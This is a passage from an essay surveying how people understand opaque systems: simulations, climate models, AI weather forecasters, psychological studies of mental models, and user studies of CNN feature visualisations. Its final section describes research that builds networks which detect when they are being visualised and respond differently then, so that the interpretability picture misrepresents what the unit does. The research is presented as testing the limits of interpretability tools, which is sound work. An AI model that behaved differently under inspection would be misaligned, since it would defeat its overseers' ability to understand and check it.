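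Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds Humphreys's definition of opacity unclear because it doesn't specify which elements are relevant or what one has to know about them. In a climate simulation that gives a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres, the relevant elements could be large, such as the computed state of the ocean at a given date. There may then be few enough to inspect, in which case the simulation isn't opaque. If the elements are single additions, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that anyone needs to.

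Beisbart considers a revised definition of opacity by Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, who in effect count a computation as opaque when people cannot check its correctness by hand. Most simulations are opaque in that sense, as is the computer-assisted proof that four colours are enough for any map, which required checking more than a thousand configurations. Beisbart accepts that this definition is clearer but thinks it is too narrow. A program that averages a billion temperatures supports his objection, because nobody could check its calculation by hand, yet everyone understands why hotter readings give a higher average. Conversely, a person can check all of Network A's arithmetic in a minute and still not see what h2 is for.

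He himself proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that it is difficult for humans to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition lets us compare how opaque different methods are. It also fits the lubricant case, where the program performed as many steps after the researchers found the ratio as before, but it had become easier to understand why the friction fell.

Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg making a similar point. If a computer followed every molecule in a glass of water, Weinberg said, we would have a mountain of computer tape and no way to recognise in it the properties that interest us, such as turbulence or temperature. To recognise them, a person needs a higher-level description, like the single number that measures order in the lubricant.

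### Explaining the program before the world

In *Varying the explanatory span*, Durán argues that simulations do explain, but that they explain their own results first and the real phenomenon only later. Other philosophers had held that a mathematical model explains something in the world and that the computer merely solves the equations. For Durán, the explanation comes from the simulation model, the version that runs on the computer, which can differ a good deal from the mathematical model. In his example, the mathematical model treats a satellite as a point, while the program represents it as three masses joined by springs, whose length affects the results.

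A simulated satellite moves round a planet in a non-circular orbit. The planet's pull stretches it more when it is close, so it expands and contracts, and some of its energy turns into heat. The plotted results show regular spikes on a line that drifts slowly downwards, which would mean that the orbit is becoming circular. Durán says that the spikes represent what a real satellite would do, while the drift comes from a rounding error in the program. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the whole plot as a description of a real satellite.

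The general point is good, but judging by his equations, he may have the wrong explanation of the drift. A satellite of mass m orbiting a planet of mass M has energy −GMm/2a and angular momentum m√(GMa(1 − e²)), where G is the gravitational constant, a is half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e is the orbit's eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle. When the satellite loses energy as heat, a gets smaller. Its angular momentum stays the same, so 1 − e² must get larger, so e gets smaller and the orbit becomes more circular. A real satellite of this kind would therefore drift in the same direction.

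Rounding errors could still contribute to the drift. The picture alone doesn't separate the two causes, and neither does knowing that the program contains rounding errors. Running the program with the heat loss switched off could test this, since any remaining drift could not come from the heat loss.

### Storms inside a computer

Weather scientists had their equations long before they could use them. In 1904 the Norwegian physicist Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed calculating the weather from the laws of motion and heat. Lewis Fry Richardson tried it by hand, spending more than a month on a six-hour forecast for a small region, and published a wildly unrealistic result in 1922. Digital computers made such calculations practical, and Parker describes three ways they have helped scientists understand the weather as well as predict it.

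One use of simulation is to supply data that nobody can collect. A supercell is a severe, rotating thunderstorm, and anyone measuring the temperature and humidity inside one would face high winds, lightning, hail and perhaps a tornado. In the early 1980s researchers began to simulate supercells in some detail, which let them study the inside of a simulated storm as if they had measured it.

Simulations of supercell storms suggested mechanisms for some of their known features, such as their tendency to travel to the right of the average wind around them. The simulations also cast doubt on some existing ideas, including one about how sinking air at the rear of a storm helps produce a tornado. A 1987 review warned that scientists still had to test several of the new mechanisms against observations of real storms. By the time of a second review in 2002, scientists had accepted some of the mechanisms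 but still regarded others as hypotheses. That review judged that scientists probably could not have reached certain conclusions from observation or theory alone.

This case is better evidence than the gold wire for the value of looking inside a simulation, because it covers two decades of work by many people and the record includes ideas that the simulations gave evidence against. After looking inside the simulations, researchers still had to propose a mechanism, and someone had to check it in a real storm.

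Simulations can also test the hypothesis that a few factors are enough to produce a phenomenon. A scientist builds a model that contains those factors and sees whether the phenomenon appears. Early computer models of the atmosphere included only a few causes and produced something like the large low-pressure systems that bring bad weather to the middle latitudes. Jule Charney, a pioneer of numerical forecasting, concluded that the models had revealed the actual cause of these systems. Parker thinks he went too far. The result supported the claim that the factors are sufficient, but nobody had tested the rival hypotheses.

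The same method helps identify the causes of global warming. When scientists ran climate models with only the natural influences of the twentieth century, such as volcanic dust and changes in the sun, the models did not produce the warming of the century's second half. When they added greenhouse gases and other human influences, the simulated temperatures roughly matched the record. Parker notes that concluding the human influences were necessary requires two assumptions, that the models represent the important processes well enough and that no major natural cause has been left out. Some people who reject the conclusion deny the second assumption and propose cosmic rays, for example, as a missing cause.

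A scientist who passes this test knows that, within the model, the warming disappears when the human influences are removed, which is more than knowing whether a prediction came true. She may still not know how each influence acts, which is one reason researchers use simulations in a third way, as things to experiment on. For instance, they might make the mountains in a climate model more realistic to see whether this changes the rainfall over the United States.

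### One complication at a time

Lorenz argued for experimenting on less realistic models. He thought that even a perfect simulation of a hurricane might leave us asking why the hurricane formed. In 1967 he wrote that the importance of mountains or water is no more evident from a full numerical solution than from the atmosphere itself. To learn what they contribute, one has to leave them out of the model.

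In *The Gap between Simulation and Understanding in Climate Modeling* (2005), Held, a climate modeller at a US government laboratory in Princeton, observed that two kinds of work in his field were drifting apart. Climate scientists put as much as they can into a model when they try to simulate the climate, and take out as much as they can when they try to understand it. The big models grew every year. There were also many small ones, but usually only two or three people had studied each, and nobody could say how they were related to the big ones.

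Held's remedy is a hierarchy of models. The first is very simple, and each further model adds a major source of complexity. Researchers study what that addition changes before they go on. He compares this with biology, where scientists who want to understand human cells can begin with the bacterium *E. coli* and proceed through fruit flies and mice. Evolution has made these organisms similar enough that what scientists learn from one can apply to another. Climate scientists have no natural equivalent, so they must build simplified models of the Earth themselves and persuade colleagues to spend years studying the same few.

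His own candidate for the *E. coli* of climate models dates from 1956. It divides the atmosphere into two layers and leaves out water vapour. Higher up the hierarchy, a model by Dargan Frierson and colleagues has a uniform surface and no clouds. Its water vapour releases heat when it condenses but has no effect on radiation, so researchers can study that heat separately from water's other effects. When they tried three ways of representing convection, the rising of warm moist air, the band of tropical rain came out differently each time. Because the rest of the model was so simple, there were far fewer possible causes to check.

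Held anticipates the objection that understanding is only a pleasant feeling for theorists, and that good simulations are what the world needs. He agrees that researchers can improve some parts of a climate model without understanding the whole. For example, they can test the code for clear-sky radiation separately against very detailed calculations. They can't yet do that for convection, where, he says, model builders tinker and improvements often come by luck.

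Some climate models exaggerate a second band of tropical rain in the eastern Pacific. A modeller who knows which part of the convection code matters for this can start there instead of trying one change after another. She can also see why another group's model does better without gradually turning her own into a copy of it. On Held's account, understanding shortens the search for better predictions. This benefit could in principle be measured, though Held offers only examples.

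Adding one component at a time can mislead when the components interact. In Network A, changing x2 from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 1 if x1 is 0, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if x1 is 1. Someone who had studied x2 only with x1 at 0 would get its effect backwards when x1 is 1. A climate model has many such interactions, so a lesson from a dry atmosphere may not hold in a wet one. The intermediate models Held insists on partly address this problem, because they show where a lesson stops holding. But nobody can try every combination, or know in advance that the lessons will hold in the most complex model.

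Researchers can also learn simple facts about the climate without building up from its parts. For example, over many years, rainfall over the whole Earth must nearly equal evaporation, because the air can store very little water. Like the proofs about Rule 110, this holds however complicated the details are.

Modellers have taken Held's advice only in part. Some years after him, Parker found that growing computing power and the demand for predictions had drawn most effort to the largest models. *A perspective on climate model hierarchies* (2017), an essay that followed an international workshop on the subject, describes where modellers had and had not used the elegance Held asked for.

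### Forecasts learned from past weather

Since about 2022, developers have trained neural networks on decades of weather records to predict the next few hours from the present state of the atmosphere. The networks forecast many days ahead by repeating this step. They match or beat the best physics-based models on many measures and run far faster. In 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began to use its own network in daily operations. Most of these networks don't have the laws of motion built in, so researchers have asked whether they learn something equivalent in training.

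Gregory Hakim and Sanjit Masanam tested one of them, Huawei's Pangu-Weather, in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2024). They gave it situations unlike any in its training records, but whose outcomes theorists could predict. When they added a steady source of heat in the tropics to an average state of the atmosphere, the network produced the expected pattern of winds and waves. A small area of low pressure grew into an Atlantic hurricane if it was strong enough at the start, but not when they set the humidity to zero. They concluded that the network had encoded realistic physics.

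A test on extreme storms had a more mixed result. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Y. Qiang Sun and colleagues trained versions of another network, FourCastNet, after removing the strongest tropical cyclones from the records. The version that had seen no cyclones above category 2 anywhere forecast ordinary weather about as well as the others, but it could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast category 5 storms accurately. Versions that had missed the strong storms in only one ocean basin had some skill at forecasting them there, so the network could apply to one ocean what it had learned from another.

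These results are compatible, because a network can respond correctly to many changes and still fail outside the range of its examples, just as the investigator's rule for network A held until she tried (2, 0). The failure did not show up in the network's accuracy on ordinary days, only in its response to a what-if question.

The experimenters in both studies relied on knowledge they already had. Hakim and Masanam could recognise the right response to tropical heating because theorists had worked it out decades earlier. Someone without the theory would have seen a pattern of winds but not known whether to believe it.

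A review of Humphreys's 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews mentions two sources of opacity. A computation may be too fast for people to follow in detail, or no explicit algorithm may link its inputs to its outputs. Storm simulations are opaque mainly because of their speed and size. The learned models are closer to the second case, because nobody has stated a rule for the weather that their arithmetic carries out, although anyone can list the arithmetic itself.

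This limits the experiments people can do on them. A researcher can set the humidity to zero, because humidity is one of the network's inputs. If she wants to keep the water vapour and remove only the heat it releases when it condenses, she can change a term in the equations of a model like Frierson's, but in the network she would first have to find which of its many weights, if any, represent that heat.

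## Psychological experiments on mental models and the feeling of understanding

The case histories show what research groups worked out with the help of their programs, but not what any one person could work out without them. Psychologists have tested individuals, mostly on simple things such as pulleys, falling blocks and zips. In some experiments they tested how well people can imagine a system in motion, and in others how well people judge their own understanding.

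### Pulleys, gears and glasses of water

In 1992 the psychologist Mary Hegarty gave people diagrams of pulley systems, each with three pulleys, one or two ropes and a weight, and studied how they worked out the parts' movements. Her main evidence was the order in which they looked at the parts. According to the summary in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning* (Davis, Marcus and colleagues, 2021), she proposed that people imagine how one part moves its neighbour, then how that neighbour moves the next part, rather than picturing the whole system moving at once.

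This is manageable with three pulleys. A person could trace network A the same way, from the inputs to h1 and h2 and then to the output. In a large network, where each unit affects thousands of others, there is no single chain to follow.

Imagining the motion is also not always the best method. In 1996 Schwartz and Black showed people two interlocking gears of different sizes, one with a knob and the other with a groove, and asked whether the knob would meet the groove when the gears turned. People can answer by imagining the gears turning or by comparing two distances. The comparison is a shortcut, like the formula for Rule 90. It works because the teeth force equal lengths of rim past the point of contact, so the knob meets the groove only if both are equally far from that point along their rims. The response times largely fitted this distinction. People who imagined the motion took longer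 the further the gears had to turn, while the angle made little difference to people who compared distances. A realistic drawing encouraged people to imagine the motion, and a schematic one encouraged them to compare distances.

In other cases imagination does better. Take two glasses of the same height, one wide and one narrow, with water up to the same level. Which one has to tip further before it spills? When Schwartz asked this in a 1999 study, 19 of the 20 people who answered without picturing the glasses were wrong. People who imagined tilting them did much better. (The narrow glass has to tip further.)

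### A physics engine in the head

A physics engine is the part of a video game that calculates, one small step at a time, how objects fall and collide. In 2013 Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum proposed that people have something similar in their minds. They showed participants towers of blocks on a screen and asked whether each would fall and in which direction. In another experiment, participants saw towers of red and green blocks on a table and judged whether more red or more green blocks would fall off if something struck the table at a given point.

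The researchers compared the answers with those of a program that applied Newton's laws to the blocks. It ran many times, with small random errors in the blocks' positions to represent the limits of human eyesight. If a tower fell in most of the runs, the program predicted it would fall. People's answers were consistent with this model.

Davis and colleagues accept that people sometimes simulate, but argue that simulation is a small part of how people reason about physical things. Suppose you shake a closed box containing a dozen objects. To simulate this, you would have to follow every collision. Yet anyone can predict that the objects will still be in the box, because things in a closed container stay there. You can use the same rule to predict that an eel will remain in a closed tank, even if you have no idea how eels swim.

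An experiment with a bouncing ball supports them. Participants watched a ball on a table with obstacles and predicted which of two targets it would reach first. Their guesses mostly fitted a simulation model. But when the obstacles were placed so that every possible path led to the same target first, people answered much sooner than the model predicted, probably because they had noticed that the details of the path didn't matter.

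People also make mistakes that an accurate engine wouldn't. In experiments by members of Davis's group, participants judged two events happening together to be more likely than one of them happening at all. Counting simulated runs could never give this result, because every run that includes both events also includes each one. Participants also often failed to notice when one or two objects appeared or vanished, although a simulation has to keep track of every object.

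The most revealing case is a pendulum whose string is cut in mid-swing. People did very badly when they had to draw the weight's path, and many drew a curve of the wrong general shape. They were much more accurate when they had to place a bucket to catch the weight. Davis and colleagues conclude that people use different methods for different tasks. A test of understanding that used only drawings would have missed what people could do with the bucket. Lipton's orrery user, who could demonstrate the motion of Mars but not describe it, may not be unusual in this.

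Many defenders of the physics engine already allow for exceptions, so the dispute is partly about how common they are. Either way, an internal model can include general rules as well as imagined motion. With the rule about closed containers, people can answer what-if questions about any number of objects, which they could not do by imagining a single shake of the box.

### What a person can learn by imagining

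In *Learning Through Simulation*, Aronowitz and Lombrozo (2020) argue that someone who imagines tipping the glasses is neither observing nor reasoning from what she already knows. Imagining resembles observation because it leaves her with a new and correct belief, and it resembles reasoning because she gets no new information from outside.

They use golf to show how imagining differs from observing. Suppose a golfer tends to expect her ball to land further left than it does. Imagining a shot shows her only where she expects the ball to land, so she has to compare it with a real shot to discover the error. People who imagine tipping glasses usually have no idea why their expectations are reliable. They would need to know this if imagining meant observing their own expectations and then inferring that the world matches them.

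The answer can also be inferred from geometry. Suppose both glasses are half full and the wide one is as wide as it is tall. When the water reaches the rim, its surface runs diagonally to the opposite edge of the base, because that diagonal divides the glass in half. In the wide glass the diagonal slopes at 45 degrees, so the water spills once the glass tips past 45 degrees. A glass half as wide has a steeper diagonal and must tip to about 63 degrees. Someone who reasons this way knows which facts support her answer, whereas someone who imagines tipping the glasses usually can't say what led to hers, or even whether it came from her sense of movement or from a mental picture.

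She can find out more by imagining it again with more water, less water, or a greater difference in width. If the wide glass always spills first, she learns that the water level doesn't affect which glass spills first. She is probing her own internal model, much as Landman's group probed their lubricant. Aronowitz and Lombrozo argue that with enough repetition she learns what her answers depend on and when to trust them, until her simulations come close to being inferences.

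This account plausibly explains how a person could get from predicting to explaining without being told the explanation, but it doesn't ensure that the explanation is right. Aronowitz and Lombrozo count something as learning only if the answer is true. A person with a mistaken model of water could repeat the exercise and get the same wrong answer each time, so at some point she has to test her answer by pouring real water.

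### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published the best-known experiments on how people judge their own understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. Then they wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

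At each stage, participants re-rated how much they had known at the start. Ylikoski reports that the ratings dropped strongly each time and that people were often shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was weaker for film plots, facts such as national capitals, and procedures such as cooking pasta.

In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) replicated the illusion for devices in three studies with 607 participants in total. They also found that power made people more overconfident in general but had only a small effect on the illusion. This fits Keil's view that the illusion is more specific than general overconfidence.

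The meaning of the fall in ratings is less certain. A person who asks "How does this work?" about a wireless speaker usually wants to know which buttons to press. People may therefore first rate how well they can use a device, then lower the rating when they realise the question is about its mechanism. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* supports this explanation. Rozenblit and Keil's training on the scale should have reduced this confusion, but may not have removed it.

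*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) reports that trying to explain one phenomenon also exposes people's illusion of understanding an unrelated one. So besides revealing a particular gap in their knowledge, such as not knowing what the slider on a zip does, the attempt may make people more cautious about explanations in general.

Written explanations could also miss knowledge that people can't put into words, as the drawings of the pendulum did. But this can't fully explain the drop in ratings, because they fell again after the diagnostic question. The experiments are good evidence that people's first ratings of their understanding are unreliable, but weaker evidence of how little people know.

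Keil suggests four reasons why people overestimate how well they understand devices. People may mistake what they could see by looking at a device for what they already know. Someone who understands what brakes do may feel that she also understands the brake lines and pads. It is hard to check an explanation without knowing what a complete one would contain. And people seldom explain how devices work, so they have few past failures to learn from.

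### Moving pictures

Anyone who learns from a display is particularly at risk of confusing what they can see with what they know. An animation of network A might show the total rising, h2 switching on and the output starting to fall. A viewer can see all of this and feel that she knows it, even though much of the information is on the screen rather than in her head.

*Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* lists moving pictures among four features of online videos that might give viewers an illusion of understanding. Another is that viewers who can follow what happens may assume they also know the mechanism behind it. But an animation could make viewers overconfident and still teach them more than a still diagram would.

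To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to measure confidence and knowledge both in people who saw the animation and in people who saw still diagrams, and switch off the screen before the test. The gear experiment suggests that the best picture depends on the question. A picture that helps people imagine the motion may be useful for describing what happens, while a plainer one may lead them to a rule that covers cases they haven't seen. Interactive simulations also let people try what-if questions, but users can move the controls and watch the results without predicting them.

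### Whether scientists are any better

Ylikoski thinks that scientists are prone to the same illusion, and that their circumstances make it harder to detect. A participant who has explained how a zip works can compare her explanation with an expert's, but a scientist working on an open question has no such explanation to compare hers with. Journals give detailed instructions for presenting data and methods but none for explanations, which are often vague. Scientists also rely on colleagues in other specialities, whose understanding they can't feel or easily test, and who have reasons to sound as if they understand.

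Several of the causes he proposes apply to people who study one system for a long time. Familiar behaviour stops puzzling them, and they may mistake this for understanding it. They may collect facts about how an event came about and assume that these facts explain it, partly because finding them was hard work. Learning to use a difficult representation, such as a mathematical theory, is a real achievement, so they may confuse mastering it with understanding what it represents. If they are very confident that a hypothesis is true, they may also think it explains more than it does.

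Ylikoski says these suggestions are speculative. He found little research on how scientists judge explanations, and he doesn't estimate how strong any of the causes is. He recommends making explanations more explicit, for instance by writing them out as arguments with all the premises stated. A scientist who tried this for "h2 cancels the total" would have to say when h2 switches on and by how much it lowers the output. The method can still miss a circular explanation, because a circular argument is logically valid.

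### Incomplete understanding and illusory understanding

Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) make the stronger claim, in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, that scientists usually believe they understand more than they do. (Keil is the psychologist from the 2002 experiments.) They argue that models that predict well make this worse, because people take good predictions as a sign that they know the causes.

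One of their examples is Isaac Newton. In the 1690s Samuel Pepys asked him which was most likely: at least one six from six dice, at least two from twelve, or at least three from eighteen. Newton calculated correctly that it was the first. But he also explained the answer in words, and that explanation was wrong and would have given wrong answers for slight variants of the problem.

Most of their evidence concerns linear regression (fitting a straight line to data) and related problems that experienced researchers get wrong. The table shows the average number of children per Canadian family, based on data from 1971 to 1976.

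| Language at home | Quebec | Other provinces | All of Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.80 | 2.14 | 1.85 |
| English | 1.64 | 1.97 | 1.95 |

French-speaking families were larger than English-speaking ones both in Quebec and outside it, but smaller in Canada as a whole. This is because families in both groups were smaller in Quebec, where about 85% of French-speaking families lived, compared with 6% of English-speaking ones. Someone who knew only the national figures could predict family size from language fairly well and still be wrong about the cause of the difference.

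One of the many replies to the article defends structural understanding, which means knowing how something is organised or what pattern it follows. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained why they have that shape. Kepler's discovery gave Newton a pattern to explain, and wasn't a failed attempt at Newton's explanation. Similarly, both comparisons of Canadian families are correct, but they answer different questions. On this view, a scientist has an illusion of understanding only if she overestimates what she knows or mistakes one kind of question for another.

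By this standard, the investigator who watched network A and found how its output depends on the total has structural understanding. She would be under an illusion only if she thought her rule also covered ablations.

Other critics also think the article ties understanding too closely to causes. Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *What Understanding Is For*, would ask whether someone's understanding is adequate for her purpose instead of whether it is complete. Koralus, Wang-Mascianica and Ragni (2026), in *The Scope of Inquiry and the Illusions of Low Expectations*, treat describing data, predicting new observations and guiding successful interventions as separate achievements, and think many illusions arise because scientists aren't clear about which one they are aiming for. Myers and Chater (2026), in *Is the "Theory-theory" of Understanding a Mistake?*, agree that scientists have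 illusions of understanding, but more radically deny that understanding consists of theories stored in the mind. If they are right, an expert may have no inner theory of the system to consult, and we can judge only what she does when asked a question.

The critics are right that incomplete understanding needn't be illusory. Shiffrin and colleagues themselves mention aircraft wing designers who aren't deceiving themselves, since they admit they can't fully explain why their models work. But this doesn't show that scientists usually know where their understanding stops. Shiffrin and colleagues say it is unclear how often they do, and argue mainly from examples, so how common the illusion is among scientists remains an open question.

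They are also too quick to call it essentially impossible to understand the basis of a large language model's output. They point to the model's many layers, its billions of weights and the uncertainty about its training data. These make a complete account very hard to follow, but Rule 110 shows that people can prove simple and useful things about a system without being able to follow its details.

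### After months with one system

Rozenblit and Keil's participants rated dozens of devices that most of them had probably never studied. By contrast, someone who has spent months with one simulation or network has seen many of her predictions fail. She may also have had to explain the system to colleagues every week, which removes one of the causes of overconfidence Keil suggests. People's trouble explaining zips therefore doesn't show that she fails to understand her system.

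There is some indirect evidence that long practice helps. Aronowitz and Lombrozo cite research in which experts in one sport were better than novices at recognising patterns in another, although physical skills transfer poorly between sports. They suggest that the experts had learned when to rely on mental simulation. But recognising patterns in a sport is different from explaining a mechanism, and players get faster and clearer feedback than most scientists do.

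*Understanding, fast and shallow* notes that researchers have found the illusion of explanatory depth in experts as well as novices. Shiffrin and colleagues add that a scientist may understand an analysis well when she submits a paper, but remember little more than its conclusion a few years later.

Davis and colleagues quote an example from the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, a regular scuba diver. She went to fetch three weight belts from a boat, put on her own, took one in each hand and slipped into the water. She sank straight to the bottom of the harbour and had to drop two of the belts to reach the ladder. She had handled such belts for years and knew that she could only just float with her own on. Afterwards she could explain at once what had happened, but she hadn't used that knowledge beforehand to work out what would happen if she carried two more.

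A psychologist could test what a researcher learns from months of exploring a system by asking her new what-if questions at the start and again each month, as in the lubricant example, along with how sure she is of each answer. If her confidence rose but her score didn't, she would have gained only familiarity. She should answer with the program closed and be free to point, sketch or build something as well as write, since people who can't draw a pendulum's path may still know where to put the bucket.

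## Experiments that show people pictures of what a network unit detects

People don't have the everyday experience with units in a neural network that they have with pulleys and glasses of water. Researchers try to make up for this with pictures of what a unit responds to, and since 2020 several groups have tested whether the pictures help people predict a unit's responses. Most of the tests use networks that name the object in a photograph, usually InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. It dates from about 2014 and was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies each of its detectors at every position in the image. In these studies a "unit" is usually one such detector, and its activation is the average over all positions.

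### How a program makes the picture

A feature visualisation is an image that a program generates to activate a chosen unit as strongly as possible. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009. The program starts with random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. Unlike in training, the network's weights stay fixed. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives each step as replacing the image x with x + η × ∂f/∂x, where f is the unit's activation, ∂f/∂x lists how fast f changes as each pixel value rises, and η sets the size of the step.

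Network A is small enough to show this by hand. Suppose its inputs must lie between 0 and 1, like the brightness of a pixel, and we want a "picture" of h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1). We start at (0.7, 0.6), where h2 is 0.3. Raising either input raises h2 by the same amount, so a step of 0.1 takes us to (0.8, 0.7), where h2 is 0.5. After a few more steps both inputs reach their limit, and the finished picture is (1, 1). (A start at (0.2, 0.1) would get nowhere, because h2 is off there and a small change doesn't switch it on.)

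With real images, the bare procedure rarely produces anything recognisable. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the usual result as noise and fine repetitive patterns, which activate the unit strongly but don't occur in real life. Developers therefore add constraints that keep the image looking natural. They can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, although this also discourages real edges. They can shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up. They can also use a second network that has learned what photographs look like. This gives the most realistic pictures, but it may then be unclear what came from the unit and what from the second network.

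A single picture may also show only part of what a unit responds to. One unit's picture suggested the top of a dog's head, including both eyes. When Olah and his co-authors generated a varied set of pictures for that unit, some had no eyes, and the unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs it responded to broadly confirmed this, and included one of a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. A unit that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called a polysemantic neuron.

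Olah and colleagues argue that generated images, though harder to obtain than the photographs in a collection that activate a unit most, have the advantage of separating what causes the unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a unit detects. The program that generates the images can draw an eye without a face. If they are right, someone who has seen the generated image should be better at predicting how the unit responds when part of a photograph is hidden.

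### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first controlled test, which used an easier task. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that activated it very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The reference images were visualisations made by Olah's method in some trials and photographs in others, and some trials had no reference images.

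In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with visualisations and 92% with photographs, and were close to chance with no reference images. With photographs they were also more confident and gave their correct answers about 3.7 seconds sooner. If we assume that people either know the answer or guess blindly, they knew it in 64% of trials with visualisations and 84% with photographs.

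A second experiment, with 23 people, found a wider gap, 72% versus 91%. Experts on such networks did no better than lay people. Using units that looked especially clear in published visualisations, instead of units picked at random, didn't help much either.

Visualisations therefore give people some information about a unit, but less than ordinary photographs do. One objection is that photographs had an unfair advantage because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that people mainly want to know how a network handles natural images. But the task doesn't test the claim about causes, because a participant could succeed by matching the general look of the images. A photograph of a dog's face would be the right choice whether the unit detects eyes or whole faces. The experimenters also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two photographs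 from opposite extremes of the unit's range.

### Hiding part of a photograph

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim about causes directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square 90 pixels wide covered up. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more, and chance was again 50%.

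The online experiments had 323 participants. Each of five conditions used the answers of 50 people, who did 18 main trials each. The first four groups saw visualisations, photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the patch that mattered most, and the fifth saw no reference images.

People who saw visualisations got 67% right, and those who saw any of the other reference images got 66% or 67%. People who saw no reference images still got 60%. They could do this because the network recognises objects, so covering the main object usually matters more than covering the background. Always choosing the copy that hides less of the main object scored 63%. The two lead authors, who had designed the test, also took it and beat the other participants by only 1 to 6 percentage points.

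This is strong evidence against the claimed advantage. If visualisations isolated causes better than photographs do, people should have done better with them on this task. Instead, they did no better than with photographs, and only about 7 points better than with no pictures at all. The task was fairly easy for one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but for most units people did little better than chance. The squares had a fixed size and couldn't always cover exactly the part of the image that mattered, so hiding parts more precisely might have shown a larger benefit.

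### Larger networks and harder questions

InceptionV1 was already old by then, and newer networks might have been easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so each unit might respond to fewer different things. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) again had people choose between two photographs, and compared nine networks. The smallest had 6.8 million weights and the largest 89 million, and some had learned from 400 million images instead of about a million. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

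With photographs as references, people got about 80% right, and the differences between networks were small. Neither size nor more training data helped, and no network was easier than GoogLeNet. Visualisations were less useful than photographs in every network that had them. (The researchers made none for the two vision transformers, a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, because there was no generally accepted way to do it.)

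They then made the questions slightly harder for two of the networks. Until then, the correct answer had been one of the photographs in the collection that activated the unit most. Now it came from around the 99th percentile, so out of a million photographs, about ten thousand would activate the unit more. Accuracy fell sharply for people who had photographs as references, and nearly to chance for people who had visualisations. The earlier scores of 80% or 90% therefore apply only to the images that activate a unit most, and someone who can recognise those may have little idea how the unit responds to nearly all the others.

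### A more natural picture

The visualisations may have been bad. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) noticed that pictures made from newer networks contain far more fine detail than photographs do. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, each with a strength and a position. Their method, MACO, fixes the strengths at their average in ordinary photographs and adjusts only the positions, which matter more when people recognise objects.

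The researchers recruited 191 people and analysed the answers of 174, excluding 17 who did significantly worse than chance. Participants again chose between two partly covered copies of a photograph. They saw visualisations made by Olah's method, MACO pictures, MACO pictures with the unimportant areas faded out, or no visualisations. Each person answered 57 questions, about 19 classes of object in each of three networks. In a pilot study, people shown no visualisations had scored 83%, because one of the covering squares often hid only background. For the main study, the researchers moved that square onto another object or a different part of the same object.

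MACO multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.5 compared with no pictures, or by about 2 with the fading. For example, if people got 60% right without pictures, they would get 79% right with MACO, or 75% with MACO and the fading. Olah's method did not do significantly better than no pictures.

The study shows that the way a picture is drawn can matter a great deal. But all the units came from the networks' output layers, where each unit stands for a named class, such as broccoli or peacock. A person who recognises broccoli in the picture can use what she already knows about broccoli to decide which square hides more of it. She can't do that for a hidden unit that responds to something she has no word for. No participants saw photographs as references, so we also can't tell whether MACO would have worked better than photographs.

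### Networks built to mislead

People can learn from a visualisation only if it reflects how the unit responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024, first released in 2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues built networks whose visualisations don't.

Suppose a network has a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. The researchers added a small classifier, E, which gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from the visualisation program. This is easy to learn, since the program starts from noise and its images never look much like photographs. They then wired up a new unit that in effect computes

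max(0, D − k × E) + max(0, F − k × (1 − E)),

where k is a very large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first part is 0 and the new unit responds to feathers. While the visualisation program is running, E is 0, so the second part is 0 and the new unit responds to doughnuts. The finished picture shows a doughnut, although the unit ignores doughnuts in photographs.

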